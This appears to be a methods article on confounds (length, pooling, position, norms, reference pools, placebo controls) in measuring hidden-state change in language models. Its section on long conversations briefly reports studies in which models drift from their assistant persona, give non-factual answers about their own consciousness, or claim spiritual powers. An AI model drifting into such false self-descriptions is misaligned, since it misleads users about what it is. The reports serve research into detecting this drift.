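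To test whether some inputs have unusually long hidden states, a researcher can divide the norm of each state at a layer by the layer's median norm. This removes the growth that all inputs share but keeps the differences between them. A token with norm 900 in a layer with a median of 827 gets a value of 1.09, and so does a token with norm 109 in a layer with a median of 100. The median is safer than the mean because massive activations hardly affect it.

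*The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) argues for angular distance on different grounds. It assumes that a hidden state's direction represents a concept and its length represents the concept's strength, and concludes that angles isolate meaning from intensity. That conclusion holds only if a single concept determines the whole vector. If two orthogonal concepts have strengths of 3 and 4, doubling the first changes the vector from $(3,4)$ to $(6,4)$. This changes the vector's direction as well as its length, and the cosine between the old and new vectors is 0.94.

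Neuroscientists face a similar problem, because a brain state can become more intense without representing anything new. In *Identifying Neural State Changes due to Gain versus Off-Manifold Displacement*, McKenzie (2026) divides a change in neural activity into three parts, relative to a reference set of familiar states: movement among those states, a change in overall strength (gain), and movement toward states outside the set. Cosine and Euclidean distance cannot separate these parts because neither takes the familiar states into account.

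McKenzie also shows that one cannot recover the starting state, or how much it was amplified, from a single observed state. This is easier with language models, because a researcher can record the hidden state before and after a layer, or with and without a change to the prompt. The researcher must still choose a reference set, and the part of the change attributed to new states depends on that choice.

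The norm can predict something without the model using it. Doubling the final hidden state has practically no effect on the output, but doubling an earlier one changes how much the updates from later layers rotate the residual stream. To test whether this matters, a researcher can rescale the hidden states at one layer to a common norm, keeping their directions, and run the remaining layers. If the predictions change, the model depended on the differences in norm.

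## Text length, pooling and position

Mean pooling averages a text's token vectors into a single vector, which depends on the number of tokens averaged. Two unrelated texts of 1,000 tokens usually have a higher cosine similarity than two unrelated texts of ten tokens. Length also affects measurements that don't use averaging, because later tokens have different positions and more text before them.

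### Why longer texts look more alike

Each hidden state is the sum of the common mean vector and a content component, $h_t = \mu + u_t$. If the content components of a text's $n$ tokens are independent, averaging gives

$$\bar h = \mu + \frac{1}{n}\sum_t u_t, \qquad \mathbb{E}\left\|\frac{1}{n}\sum_t u_t\right\|^2 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\|u\|^2}{n}.$$

The content components partly cancel, so the typical norm of their average shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt n$. The mean vector μ is the same in every token and keeps its full length. A pooled vector therefore has an energy ratio of $\rho/n$, and two unrelated texts with $m$ and $n$ tokens have a cosine of about

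$$\cos(\bar x,\bar y) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+\rho/m)(1+\rho/n)}}.$$

Mitra and Kumar derive this formula and illustrate it with random vectors in 4,096 dimensions. Their μ has norm 10, and each coordinate gets noise with a standard deviation of 1, so $\rho = 4096/100 \approx 41$. Two single tokens have a cosine of 0.02 because the noise in each has a norm of about 64. Averaging 100 tokens reduces that norm to 6.4, and two 100-token texts have a cosine of 0.71. A 100-token text and a 333-token text have a cosine of 0.79. These differences come entirely from length, since the texts have no content.

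The effect vanishes at both extremes of ρ:

| Energy ratio of single tokens | Cosine of two 100-token texts | Cosine of two 200-token texts | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.01 | 0.9999 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 |
| ρ = 1 | 0.990 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| ρ = 41 | 0.709 | 0.830 | 0.121 |
| ρ = 141 | 0.415 | 0.587 | 0.172 |
| ρ = 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| μ = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When ρ is near zero, even single tokens have a cosine close to 1, so averaging cannot raise it much further. When μ is zero, the averages have no shared direction to approach. Doubling the number of averaged tokens from $n$ to $2n$ raises the cosine most when $\rho = n\sqrt2$.

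The estimates of ρ for GPT-2 and Gemma-2 2B were mostly around 1 or lower, so the increase in real models may be only a few thousandths. Even an increase that small can affect which text pairs look most alike, because the cosines of all pairs then lie in a narrow band near 1.

Euclidean distance depends on text length even without a shared mean. The squared distance between two unrelated pooled texts of $m$ and $n$ tokens is $\mathbb{E}\|u\|^2(1/m+1/n)$. In the random-vector example, two 100-token texts are therefore about 9 units apart, and two 400-token texts are about 4.5 units apart.

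Tokens in a text are not independent, because they share a topic, language and style. Let $r$ be the average cosine between the content components of two tokens in the same text, and assume equal norms. The pooled energy ratio is then $\rho\left(r+\frac{1-r}{n}\right)$, which levels off once $n$ is much larger than $1/r$. With $\rho=1$ and $r=0.1$, two unrelated texts have a cosine of 0.50 at one token, 0.84 at ten, 0.90 at a hundred, and never more than 0.91. Differences in length therefore matter most among short texts.

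### The opposite effect of a massive token

A massive activation on a start token can reverse the effect. The start token has nearly the same hidden state in every text, and its weight in the average is $1/n$, so it makes short texts look alike. If its norm is $G$, the other tokens have independent content of norm $s$, and μ is zero, two unrelated texts of $n$ tokens have a cosine of

$$\frac{G^2}{G^2+(n-1)s^2}.$$

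With $G=100$ and $s=1$, this is 0.99 at 100 tokens, 0.91 at 1,000 and 0.50 at 10,000. If the ordinary tokens also share a mean vector $\mu$ orthogonal to the start token's vector, the cosine falls until $n$ is roughly $G/\|\mu\|$ and then rises again. Studies of short and long texts could therefore find opposite relations between length and similarity in the same model.

Unequal lengths cause larger errors. Suppose the start token has norm 100 and every other token in both texts is the same vector of norm 1, orthogonal to it. A 100-token text and a 200-token text then have a cosine of 0.95. For a 10-token text and a 1,000-token text, the cosine falls to 0.19, because the start token dominates the first average and the ordinary tokens dominate the second. Leaving the start token out of both averages gives a cosine of 1 for both pairs.

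### Length and "Python proximity"

Mitra and Kumar tested whether text length could explain why models trained on code seem to route other programming languages through Python. They used 164 programming problems with parallel solutions in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. For each problem, they mean-pooled each solution at the middle layers and computed Python proximity, the cosine between Python and another language minus that language's average cosine with the remaining ones.

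They then tried to predict Python proximity from three properties of the solutions: the ratio of the shortest solution's token count to the longest's, the spread in syntax tree depth, and the share of tokens the solutions had in common. The length ratio alone explained 72% of the variance in CodeLlama-7B, 75% in its Python-specialized version, 67% in CodeLlama-13B and 52% in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The other two properties added almost nothing.

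When they replaced cosine with CKA in CodeLlama-7B, all three properties together explained only 13% of the variance, and the standardized coefficient for length changed from +0.86 to −0.37. They conclude that the privileged position of Python was an artifact of the metric. For natural-language sentences in Mistral-7B, the length ratio explained 23% of the variance in cosine between English and French and 33% between English and German, but less than 1% of the variance in CKA for the same sentences.

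These results are good evidence that mean-pooled cosine varies with length, but the explanation has several problems that affect what the study implies about Python.

#### The direction of the effect

Python solutions have the fewest tokens on average. Mitra and Kumar say this mechanically inflates Python's cosine with the other languages, but their formula predicts the opposite, because a shorter text has a larger $\rho/n$ and therefore a lower cosine with every other text.

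Suppose ρ is 41, as in their paper, and the Python solution has 100 tokens while the solutions in the other languages have 150 each. If length were the only influence, Python would have a cosine of 0.75 with each of the other languages, and they would have a cosine of 0.79 with one another. Python proximity would be −0.04. Lengthening the Python solution to 140 tokens would raise it to about −0.01. The formula agrees with the positive coefficient they found, because proximity rises as the lengths become more equal. But it also implies that length makes Python look further from the other languages than it is.

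The regression also measures how proximity varies between problems, while the claim about Python concerns average proximity. Even if length explained all of the variation, the average could still be positive. The predicted proximity for solutions of equal length would test the claim more directly.

The length ratio is a rough predictor because the formula depends on $1/m+1/n$. Two 10-token texts and two 1,000-token texts both have a ratio of 1, but with $\rho=1$ the formula gives cosines of 0.91 and 0.999. In the random-vector experiment, the shorter text always had 100 tokens, so cosine fell as the ratio rose. In the code data, cosine rose with the ratio. The formula allows both patterns, so the sign of the coefficient is a weak test of the formula.

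#### The assumption about anisotropy

Mitra and Kumar assume that μ is much longer than the typical noise vector, $\|\mu\| \gg \sigma\sqrt d$. In their synthetic data, μ has norm 10 and the noise has norm 64, which breaks this assumption. The formula still works because it needs only the averaged noise to behave regularly. If μ had been ten times as long as the noise, the cosine would have changed by about 0.00004 between the shortest and longest texts, and their plot would have looked flat.

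The same confusion affects their reading of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. They compared 400 synthetic captions of different lengths with one image of random noise. Caption length explained 21% of the variance in cosine when they used the end-of-text token, as CLIP normally does, and less than 1% with mean pooling. They argue that CLIP's embeddings are less anisotropic, so ρ is small and averaging has little effect. But weaker anisotropy makes ρ larger, and by their formula a larger ρ strengthens the length effect until ρ is well above the number of tokens.

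Comparing every caption with one fixed vector $v$ also changes the formula, to

$$\cos(\bar x,v) \approx \frac{\cos(\mu,v)}{\sqrt{1+\rho/n}}.$$

If the mean caption vector is nearly orthogonal to the image vector, the length effect is small and ordinary differences between captions can hide it. Measuring ρ and $\cos(\mu,v)$ in CLIP would show whether this explains the result.

#### The CKA scores

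The formula Mitra and Kumar print for CKA does not subtract the mean, and the surrounding text suggests that this is not a misprint. They write that linear CKA is not invariant to translation, but also that they want to ignore the translation μ, which only centered CKA does.

The average CKA between English and French in Mistral-7B was 0.9997, which was interpreted as near-complete convergence. Without centering, however, two unrelated sets of hidden states with participation ratio $P$ would score at least about $1/(1+\rho^2/P)$, which is also 0.9997 when $\rho=0.55$ and $P=1{,}000$.

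Centering alone might not have lowered the score, because CKA was computed only over tokens that appear in both sentences, with a minimum of three. With five tokens and a participation ratio of 500, the chance level would be about 0.99. A start token with a massive activation could also push the score toward 1 if it was among the shared tokens. Comparing each English sentence with a random French one would show how much of the 0.9997 score depends on the sentences being translations of each other.

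The sign reversal is hard to interpret for another reason. Mitra and Kumar also report a length coefficient of +0.51 for the RV coefficient, an older measure of similarity between matrices. For centered data, the RV coefficient and linear CKA are the same quantity by definition, so the two calculations must have differed, perhaps in the centering or the choice of tokens, and that difference changed the sign.

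### Centering and length matching

Earlier geometric studies had placed C-like languages or Go at the center of code models' representations, while studies of model behavior had pointed to Python. Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026) revisited the question in *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, controlling for both anisotropy and length. They took 7,735 solutions to competitive programming problems in 11 languages, keeping the shortest accepted solution for each problem and language. They then mean-pooled the hidden states of StarEncoder, CodeLlama-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

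Random solutions had cosines between 0.74 and 0.98, depending on the model and layer. Diera and colleagues describe this as severe anisotropy, but part of the similarity comes from pooling. Single tokens with $\rho=3$ have a baseline cosine of 0.25, and averaging 100 independent tokens into each vector would raise it to 0.97. The high cosines show that pooled code vectors need centering, but they are weak evidence of anisotropy in individual tokens.

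Length was a second confound. The average solution had 279 characters in Python and 1,705 in Rust. Pairs of languages with larger differences in length had lower cosines between their average vectors, with rank correlations of 0.24 to 0.49 in absolute value. The cosine between a language and English problem descriptions followed average code length much more closely in CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder, where the correlation peaked at 0.88 and 0.96, but it never exceeded 0.23 in StarEncoder. With only 11 languages, even a correlation of 0.96 cannot separate length from other traits that vary with it. For example, Python and Ruby have the shortest solutions, but they might also resemble English in style.

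#### Why centering is not enough

Centering removes the rise in cosine between unrelated texts, but related texts can still look more similar when they are longer. Suppose two texts have the same text-level content $a$, and each token adds independent variation $e_t$ to it. After centering, their pooled vectors have a cosine of about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+q/m)(1+q/n)}}, \qquad q = \frac{\mathbb{E}\|e\|^2}{\|a\|^2}.$$

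With $q=100$, two 100-token texts with identical content have a centered cosine of 0.50, and two 400-token texts have 0.80. The cosine rises because longer texts give a more precise estimate of the same content, but a researcher could easily mistake the rise for better agreement between the texts.

#### Choosing texts of similar length

Diera and colleagues therefore compared only solutions of 200 to 800 characters. This reduced the ratio of the longest to the shortest average length across languages from 6.1 to 1.6 and left at least 146 solutions per language. A limit of 1,500 characters would have kept about 25% more solutions but increased the variation in length.

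The matching changed which solutions represent each language. The average Python solution in the window is longer than usual (384 characters instead of 279), while the average Java solution is shorter (500 instead of 825). Only 23% of the Rust solutions remain. If harder problems need longer code, the comparison is between Python on harder problems and Rust on easier ones. Diera and colleagues limit their geometric claims to code of comparable length for this reason. Comparing solutions to the same problem only when their lengths are close would avoid much of the selection but leave a smaller sample.

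Matching texts by token count is better than matching them by character count, because the average is taken over tokens. A researcher can draw the same number of tokens from each text, preferably from the same range of positions, and average the results over many draws.

Another option is to correct the norms. Token-level noise inflates the squared norm of a pooled vector, but does not bias the dot product of two separate texts. Replacing $\|\bar h\|^2$ with the average dot product between different tokens of the same text,

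$$\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} h_i\cdot h_j,$$

removes the inflation if the token-level variation is independent. Used after centering, it would give both pairs in the $q=100$ example an expected cosine of about 1. Neighboring tokens usually share some of their variation, which leaves part of the bias in place, and the estimate is unstable when a text has little content of its own.

#### What remained of the pivot claim

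With centering and length matching, Diera and colleagues found no central programming language. Python and Ruby were close to each other in all three models. C and C++ were close in StarEncoder and Qwen2.5-Coder, but less so in CodeLlama.

Proximity to English was more consistent. Ruby, Kotlin, Python and JavaScript came closest in every model, while Java, C, C++ and Go were furthest. The remaining differences in length do not explain this order. C++ had the shortest solutions in the window but ranked near the bottom, while Kotlin and JavaScript had longer ones but ranked near the top. Shared vocabulary doesn't explain it either, since Java was among the furthest languages despite sharing the most words with the English descriptions.

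Diera and colleagues also tested whether a language's representation space is useful as an intermediate step. They learned rotations that map two languages into the space of a third, then searched among 100 candidates for solutions to the same problem. In code-to-code searches, the six best intermediate languages had average ranks within 0.46 of one another, and Python came tenth of 11. In English-to-code searches, Ruby and Python were clearly the best, with mean reciprocal ranks (the average of one divided by the correct solution's rank) of 0.141 and 0.124, compared with about 0.05 for random guessing.

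Python therefore seems to have a special relation to English but not to be central among programming languages. The rotations are part of the test, so the result does not show that the models use Ruby or Python as an intermediate step.

The two studies also differ on the evidence for the older claim that multilingual models use English internally. Mitra and Kumar treat the claim as resting on mean-pooled cosine. Diera and colleagues describe other evidence, including experiments that decode intermediate hidden states into English words or transplant hidden states between prompts. A length artifact in mean-pooled cosine would not undermine those experiments.

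### The same text at different positions

Length matching equalizes the number of tokens but not their positions. In *Short Data, Long Context*, Huber, Chang and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of position by repeating one block of 2,048 tokens 64 times in the input to Llama-4 Scout. They compared the last content token of each block with the same token in the first block. The cosine fell below 1 even though the text was identical, and it fell further in deeper layers. The cosine did not decline steadily with distance, so subtracting a linear trend in position would not remove the effect.

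Huber and colleagues attribute the change to rotary position embedding (RoPE), but this explanation is incomplete. RoPE rotates the query and key vectors in attention by an angle that depends on position, which makes attention scores depend on the distance between two tokens. If the blocks cannot attend to one another, as Huber and colleagues say, these distances are the same in every block, and RoPE alone should leave the hidden states identical. The differences could come from rounding, from another part of the model that uses absolute position, or from attention between blocks after all. In the last case, the later copies would also differ in context, because they could attend to the earlier ones.

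Whatever the cause, a study of drift in that model would report a change even where the local text had not changed. Huber and colleagues used a single text, so the effect may be larger or smaller for other texts.

### Measuring the effect of distant context

A researcher can avoid the position problem by changing the earlier text and leaving the measured tokens where they are. Sun and Hsieh (2024), in *How much do contextualized representations encode long-range context?*, shuffled the tokens of a long prefix and compared the hidden states of the unchanged tokens after it. Shuffling preserves the prefix's length and token frequencies, so position, length and vocabulary stay constant across the comparison. They computed about 100,000 such comparisons for each model.

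Their score, anisotropy-calibrated cosine similarity, is the average cosine between the original and altered hidden states minus a baseline $A$ from random pairs. They interpret a low score as strong dependence on the distant context.

This is the subtraction Ethayarajh used, and it has the same weakness. The remaining score still shrinks as $A$ rises, so a model with a higher baseline seems to depend more on distant context even if its content components changed by the same amount.

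The problem affects one of Sun and Hsieh's main conclusions. Transformers with RoPE scored low on texts longer than those in their training data, and Sun and Hsieh concluded that noise in the distant text influenced these models too much. But they note that the low scores came mainly from higher anisotropy. They also found that $A$ rises as a prefix becomes more disordered, so part of the score's decline with wider shuffling comes from the baseline. Dividing by $1-A$, or centering the hidden states, would show how much of the conclusion holds.

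Their contrast between recurrent and hybrid models depends on the shape of the curves. Recurrent models carry the past in a state of fixed size, and hybrid models add attention. In the purely recurrent models, shuffling the distant part of the prefix hardly changed the score, but the score dropped sharply once the shuffling came close to the measured tokens. In the hybrid models, the score declined gradually. Plotting $A$ over the same range would show whether the baseline contributes to this difference.

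### Recurrent states that grow with length

Mamba is a recurrent design in which each token updates a running state. This state is separate from the hidden state in the residual stream, but researchers measure its norm and distances in similar ways. In a simplified version, the state follows $s_t = \lambda s_{t-1} + z_t$, where λ is between 0 and 1 and determines how much of the past remains. If the inputs $z_t$ are independent, with mean zero and expected squared norm $v$, and the state starts at zero, then

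$$\mathbb{E}\|s_t\|^2 = v\,\frac{1-\lambda^{2t}}{1-\lambda^2}.$$

The norm grows at first and then levels off. With $\lambda=0.9$, it levels off after a few dozen tokens at 2.3 times the norm of one input. With $\lambda=0.999$, it is still growing after 1,000 tokens and approaches 22 times the norm of one input. The distance between early and late states can therefore be large only because the late state has accumulated over more tokens.

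Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Modulation*, measured the largest state norm in any layer of a Mamba-2 model with 1.3 billion parameters, using mathematical texts (ProofPile) and books (PG19):

| Text length in tokens | ProofPile | PG19 |
|---|---|---|
| 1K | 131 | 159 |
| 2K | 175 | 161 |
| 4K | 893 | 166 |
| 8K | 1,331 | 876 |
| 16K | 1,142 | 1,241 |
| 64K | 1,158 | 1,243 |

They describe the norms as diverging, but the values level off after 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, as their convergence theorem would suggest. The growth is uneven. On PG19, the norm barely changes up to 4,000 tokens but is five times as large at 8,000, which the simple formula does not explain. Since these are maxima over layers, a single layer could be responsible.

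A larger norm does not necessarily harm the model. In *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) studied why Mamba models often fail on texts longer than their training texts. In a Mamba-2 model with 130 million parameters, the spread of the state's values was almost twice as large at position 8,192 as at 2,048, the training length. They then briefly continued training, starting each text from the final state of another text. The retrained model handled long texts well, even though its state had a higher norm than before at almost every position. The retraining had improved the match between the states that occurred in training and those that occurred later.

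They also measured the influence of early text without comparing states. They gave a model the full text and then only its recent part, and computed the difference between the two predictions for the next token. Models that failed on long texts depended too much on the earliest tokens. This measure compares predictions, so a change in the state's norm affects it only if the predictions change.

### Claims about long conversations

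Studies of long conversations face these problems together, because later turns differ from earlier ones in position, amount of context and often answer length. Their conclusions therefore depend largely on how they control for these differences.

Lampinen and colleagues, who found that answers about a model's consciousness crossed a factuality boundary during a conversation, have some of the best. Their score sums the difference between the classifier's values for the factual and the non-factual answer to each question:

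$$\mathrm{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i,a_i^+) - \phi(q_i,a_i^-)\right].$$

The classifier is linear, so any vector that a late position adds to both answers cancels when their scores are compared. If both answers' norms grow by the same factor, the margin can grow but its sign cannot change. The reversal therefore requires a change in how the two answers differ.

Other comparisons make length an even less likely explanation. When the model played both sides of an argument about consciousness, the margin moved back and forth with the role, even though the text kept getting longer. A science fiction story about a civilization inside the sun hardly changed the margin, and a story about a conscious language model changed it much less than the conversations did. The reversal also appeared when the model had itself taken part in the conversation, so it does not come only from replaying another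 model's words.

Gemma 3 27B's accuracy changed along with its representations. Its accuracy on consciousness questions fell from 86% with no prior conversation to 36% after the conversation, while on general science questions it fell only from 99% to 95%. In another conversation, in which the model claimed spiritual powers, its accuracy on questions about that topic fell from 78% to zero. Lampinen and colleagues interpret the changes as role-play. They tested few conversations and did not establish whether the direction they measured causes the answers.

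Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, tracked a model's persona over a conversation. They subtracted the average hidden state of responses in which the model played other characters from the average for its normal responses as an assistant. They then averaged the hidden states within each turn and projected the result onto this direction. Averaging creates no length bias here, because the projection of an average equals the average of the projections:

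$$w\cdot\bar h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_t w\cdot h_t.$$

A longer response gives a more precise value, but the expected value stays the same if its tokens have the same distribution. A change with position could still move the projection if that change has a component along $w$.

They found that coding and other practical tasks kept the models near their usual persona, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature moved them away from it. If position alone caused this movement, it should have appeared in both kinds of conversation, provided they were similar in length. Limiting the hidden states to their normal range along this direction also reduced harmful and bizarre responses, which is evidence that the direction affects behavior.

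*ContextEcho* (2026) measures persona drift through behavior instead of hidden states. It scores 23 models' responses during long coding sessions relative to each model's own responses after filler text. Several models drifted substantially on questions about identity and tone, while drift on factual control questions stayed near zero for nearly all of them. Drift began almost immediately in some models and after tens of steps in others, and one model hardly changed over 1,500 steps. A steady effect of length would have produced a more uniform pattern.

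These results may not contradict the finding in *The Assistant Axis* that coding conversations stay stable, because the sessions, models and measures all differ. A model's tone could also change without much movement along one direction in its hidden states.

*SPASM* (2026) measures drift in simulated dialogues by asking a persona the same questions before and during a conversation. It embeds the answers and computes the cosine distance from the first answer. This distance alone does not separate a change of persona from a change in the length or wording of the answers. Even two answers generated under identical conditions would usually be some distance apart. The summary score adds the distances over all turns, so a constant distance of 0.1 would add up to about 2 over 20 turns without any drift. Asking the questions twice before the conversation would give an estimate of this constant distance,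 and comparing answers of similar length would reduce the effect of pooling.

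## Choosing controls and testing a claim of change

Before attributing a distance between hidden states to a change in content, a researcher has to rule out length, position, norms, and a few dominant coordinates or tokens. There are many possible corrections, so it is easy to keep trying them until one gives the expected answer. Working in a fixed order makes this less likely:

1. State which property supposedly changed, and list what the score should ignore.
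2. For each condition, report the norms, the baseline cosine, the largest coordinate's share of the variance and of the baseline, and the tokens with massive activations.
3. Run a placebo comparison on a pair that differs in the nuisance but not in the claimed property.
4. Fit any corrections on a stated pool of inputs, apply them identically to every condition, and repeat both comparisons.
5. Check whether the change affects the model's behavior.

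### Describing the conditions

A shift shared by all inputs may count as a change or be ignored, depending on the claim. The researcher should decide which before seeing any distances.

As an invented example, suppose a researcher suspects that long emotional conversations change how a model represents 20 fixed questions. The model receives each question alone, after 8,000 tokens of neutral text, and after an emotional conversation of the same length. The researcher averages the hidden states of the question's own tokens at one layer and describes the three conditions:

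| Condition (invented data) | Median norm | Baseline cosine | Largest coordinate's share of variance | Massive activations within the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 100 | 0.60 | 6% | first full stop |
| After neutral text | 118 | 0.72 | 11% | none |
| After emotional conversation | 119 | 0.72 | 11% | none |

Questions asked alone differ from the rest in every column. Norms and the baseline cosine are higher after any long text, so raw Euclidean distances and uncentered cosines would be misleading. In this imaginary model, the first full stop of the input has a massive activation. That full stop is part of the question only when no other text comes before it, so the researcher has to exclude the same token in all three conditions.

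The neutral text and the conversation match in every column, which makes the neutral text a reasonable placebo. They may still differ in ways the columns don't measure.

### Placebo comparisons

An influential control comes from research on how words change meaning. Researchers had compared word vectors from different decades and proposed several laws, such as that frequent words change more slowly and words with many senses change faster. In *Outta Control*, Dubossarsky, Weinshall and Grossman (2017) tested these laws by shuffling texts across decades. Each artificial decade then mixed texts from all periods, so no word could really change meaning between decades. They argued that a genuine law should disappear or weaken in the shuffled corpus. They concluded that the relation with frequency was largely an artifact of the word vectors, and that the relation with number of senses came largely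 from frequency.

Such an artifact can arise because averages of fewer vectors lie further apart, as with short mean-pooled texts. If a word's vector for a period is the average of independent occurrences, a word with 100 occurrences in each period seems to move ten times as far as a word with 10,000, even when neither word's usage changes. The average pairwise distance used in newer studies avoids this particular bias because it averages distances instead of vectors.

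Shuffling also works for shorter periods. Kopteva (2026), in *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents*, sampled posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, about every six hours for two months. Word counts in consecutive samples had an average cosine distance of 0.008. When Kopteva shuffled the order of the samples, the average rose to 0.016. Samples close together in time therefore had more similar word counts than samples further apart, although the test does not identify the cause.

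Another of Kopteva's controls shows how little a placebo can establish with few repetitions. Each sample contained recent, middle-aged and older posts, and the control compared the distances between these groups with the distances after shuffling. The gap between middle-aged and older posts was larger than its shuffled value in 10 of 13 checks. If the checks were independent and equally likely to go either way, a result at least this high would occur about 5% of the time. But the other two pairs of age groups gave 6 and 7 out of 13, so the evidence for a real gap is weak.

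#### A placebo that differs in the wrong way

A placebo can fail to isolate the intended cause if it introduces its own nuisance effect. Tanner (2026), in *Measuring What Persists*, studied whether long contexts erode the identity of an AI agent called Ada, a version of Claude Sonnet given a 4,200-token description of its character. Tanner asked Ada three questions, 50 times each, and recorded the first ten tokens of every answer. The distance between two questions measured how much the distributions of these openings differed. These distances compare outputs rather than hidden states, but the same problem with choosing a control arises.

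With about 143,000 or 259,000 tokens of bureaucratic text before the questions, a summary of the three distances fell by about 1%, and the 95% interval excluded the original value. The model without Ada's character description showed no change at any length. Tanner first concluded that long contexts were weakening the agent's identity.

However, the bureaucratic text was a single repeated passage. When Tanner replaced it with varied text of up to 150,000 tokens, the distances didn't change at all. Tanner therefore withdrew the original interpretation and attributed the drift to repetition. The significance test had not revealed the problem because the repetition affected every sample in that condition. Comparison with the model without the description had not revealed it either, because repetition seems to have affected only the agent with a description. Tanner did not test varied text at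 259,000 tokens, so length could still have an effect beyond 150,000 tokens.

The null result also has a weakness. The distances were at their maximum, meaning that no two questions got answers with the same opening, and the model without a character description scored the maximum too. Ada could therefore have lost its entire identity without changing this score, as long as its answers to different questions still opened differently.

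#### Testing whether the score can detect a change

A null result is informative only if the score would have detected a real change. A researcher can check this by adding a known change and repeating the measurement.

*Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) examines how OpenCoder-1.5B represents 169 elements of the Python language, such as the `for` loop, during training. For each element, Wilam tracked the 5% of neurons that respond to it most, and found no sign that the membership of these sets settled. (These neurons are hidden units of the feed-forward networks, not coordinates of the residual stream.) To test whether the method could detect settling, Wilam inserted artificial settling into the measured series. The method detected about 99% of the abrupt cases, but none of the gradual cases that began at 1 trillion tokens of training or later. It raised no false alarms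 in 338 unaltered series. The data therefore rule out abrupt settling over most of the training run, but not slow settling near its end.

Wilam also estimated the noise by giving two independently drawn sets of test prompts to the same trained checkpoint. The two resulting sets of neurons overlapped by 84%, so the remaining 16% is apparent change in an unchanged model. At the end of training, the change over 20,000 to 30,000 steps was still about twice the noise level after Wilam subtracted that 16%.

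#### Matching individual phrases

With short texts, a researcher can match the treatment and the placebo almost word for word. In *Meaning Contracts*, Godoy Ortiz (2026) asked whether hidden states move when a phrase becomes more specific. The treatment narrows "report" to "audit report" and then to "environmental audit report". The placebo changes "report" to "written report" and then to "written dated report", adding words that mostly describe what is already typical of a report. Godoy Ortiz matched token counts by hand, sentence by sentence, and accepted some awkward wording.

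In all four models, narrowing the meaning moved the hidden states further than the placebo did. The difference probably understates the effect, because the placebo also narrows the meaning a little: not every report is written and dated. The placebo matches the token count but not everything else. For example, "environmental" and "audit" may be rarer words than "written" and "dated". A further control could use equally rare adjectives that leave the type of report open.

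#### The audit's result

In the invented audit, the centered cosine distance from the question alone is 0.12 after the emotional conversation and 0.11 after neutral text of the same length. Without the neutral text as a placebo, the researcher would report a drift of 0.12, although only 0.01 of it is specific to the emotional conversation.

Whether an average difference of 0.01 can be distinguished from zero depends on how much the difference varies between conversations and how many conversations are measured. Suppose there are 40 conversations, each paired with its own neutral text, and the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.04. The 95% interval is then −0.003 to 0.023, so the data are compatible with no effect. With 400 conversations and the same standard deviation, the interval is 0.006 to 0.014, which is clear evidence of a small effect.

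The researcher has to calculate the interval over conversations, not over all combinations of conversations and questions. The 20 questions that follow one conversation share its text, so their distances are not independent. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) reports that for one intervention on a language model, a test that treated 240 items as independent gave a p-value of 0.0027. A test that accounted for their grouping into 12 pairs gave 0.019, which was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

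Subtracting 0.11 from 0.12 can also hide an effect, because the conversation and the neutral text could move a hidden state equally far in different directions. The researcher should also measure the distance between the two final states, using the distance between the final states of two different neutral texts as the placebo. If two neutral texts leave the hidden states 0.08 apart, and a conversation and a neutral text leave them 0.09 apart, the excess is again 0.01. If the second distance were 0.12, the excess would be 0.04, and the subtraction would have missed most of the effect. This can happen when a conversation partly reverses the movement that any long text produces.

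### Choosing the reference pool

Centering subtracts the mean of a reference pool, so the measured change depends on the choice of pool, and a poor choice can mislead. Suppose two texts have the hidden states $(9,3)$ and $(11,3)$ in condition A, and $(9,-3)$ and $(11,-3)$ in condition B. Both texts move 6 units in the same direction from A to B. The mean is $(10,3)$ in A, $(10,-3)$ in B and $(10,0)$ over all four points.

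| Vector subtracted | Text 1 in A and B | Text 2 in A and B | Cosines between A and B | Distance between the cluster means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (9, 3) and (9, −3) | (11, 3) and (11, −3) | 0.80 and 0.86 | 6 |
| One shared mean | (−1, 3) and (−1, −3) | (1, 3) and (1, −3) | −0.80 and −0.80 | 6 |
| Each condition's own mean | (−1, 0) and (−1, 0) | (1, 0) and (1, 0) | 1 and 1 | 0 |

Centering each condition on its own mean removes any shift between the condition means, so conditions that differ only by that shift look identical. Subtracting one shared mean from every condition preserves the shift. Likewise, standardizing each condition with its own mean and standard deviation hides changes in spread as well as shifts, while using shared values preserves both.

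Subtracting separate means is appropriate when the claim concerns only how the inputs relate to one another. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) compared the hidden states of 5,000 nouns in eight language models. They subtracted a separate mean for each model, layer and type of prompt before measuring which nouns were similar. This suits their question because an offset shared by all the nouns in a prompt carries no information about which of them are similar. The same centered vectors could not show how far one type of prompt moves the nouns relative to another.

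A shared mean also depends on how many inputs come from each condition. If 90% of the pool came from condition A, the mean would be $(10, 2.4)$, and text 1 would have a cosine of −0.35 between the conditions instead of −0.80. The hidden states are the same in both cases. Giving each condition equal weight avoids this dependence. So does taking the mean from separate texts in the same format, at the same layer and at similar positions.

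Centering on the mean of a very small pool can determine the result by itself. Kopteva averaged the vectors of the posts in each of three age groups and centered the three averages on the mean of the same sample. The average angle between them was 120.0°. Three vectors of equal norm that sum to zero are always 120° apart, so the result comes from the centering and not from the posts. Kopteva points this out and uses 120° as the baseline, rather than the roughly 90° expected for independent random vectors.

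The pool should also be chosen without regard to the hypothesis. Godoy Ortiz tested another correction, which rescales directions by their variance, on 1,200 sentences from 10 subject areas in five languages. Godoy Ortiz estimated the variances at a given layer from all 1,200 sentences, without using information about which pairs should be similar. Fitting the correction separately to each category could have created differences between categories. The order of the categories stayed the same when the variances were estimated on separate sentences.

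### When a correction removes too much

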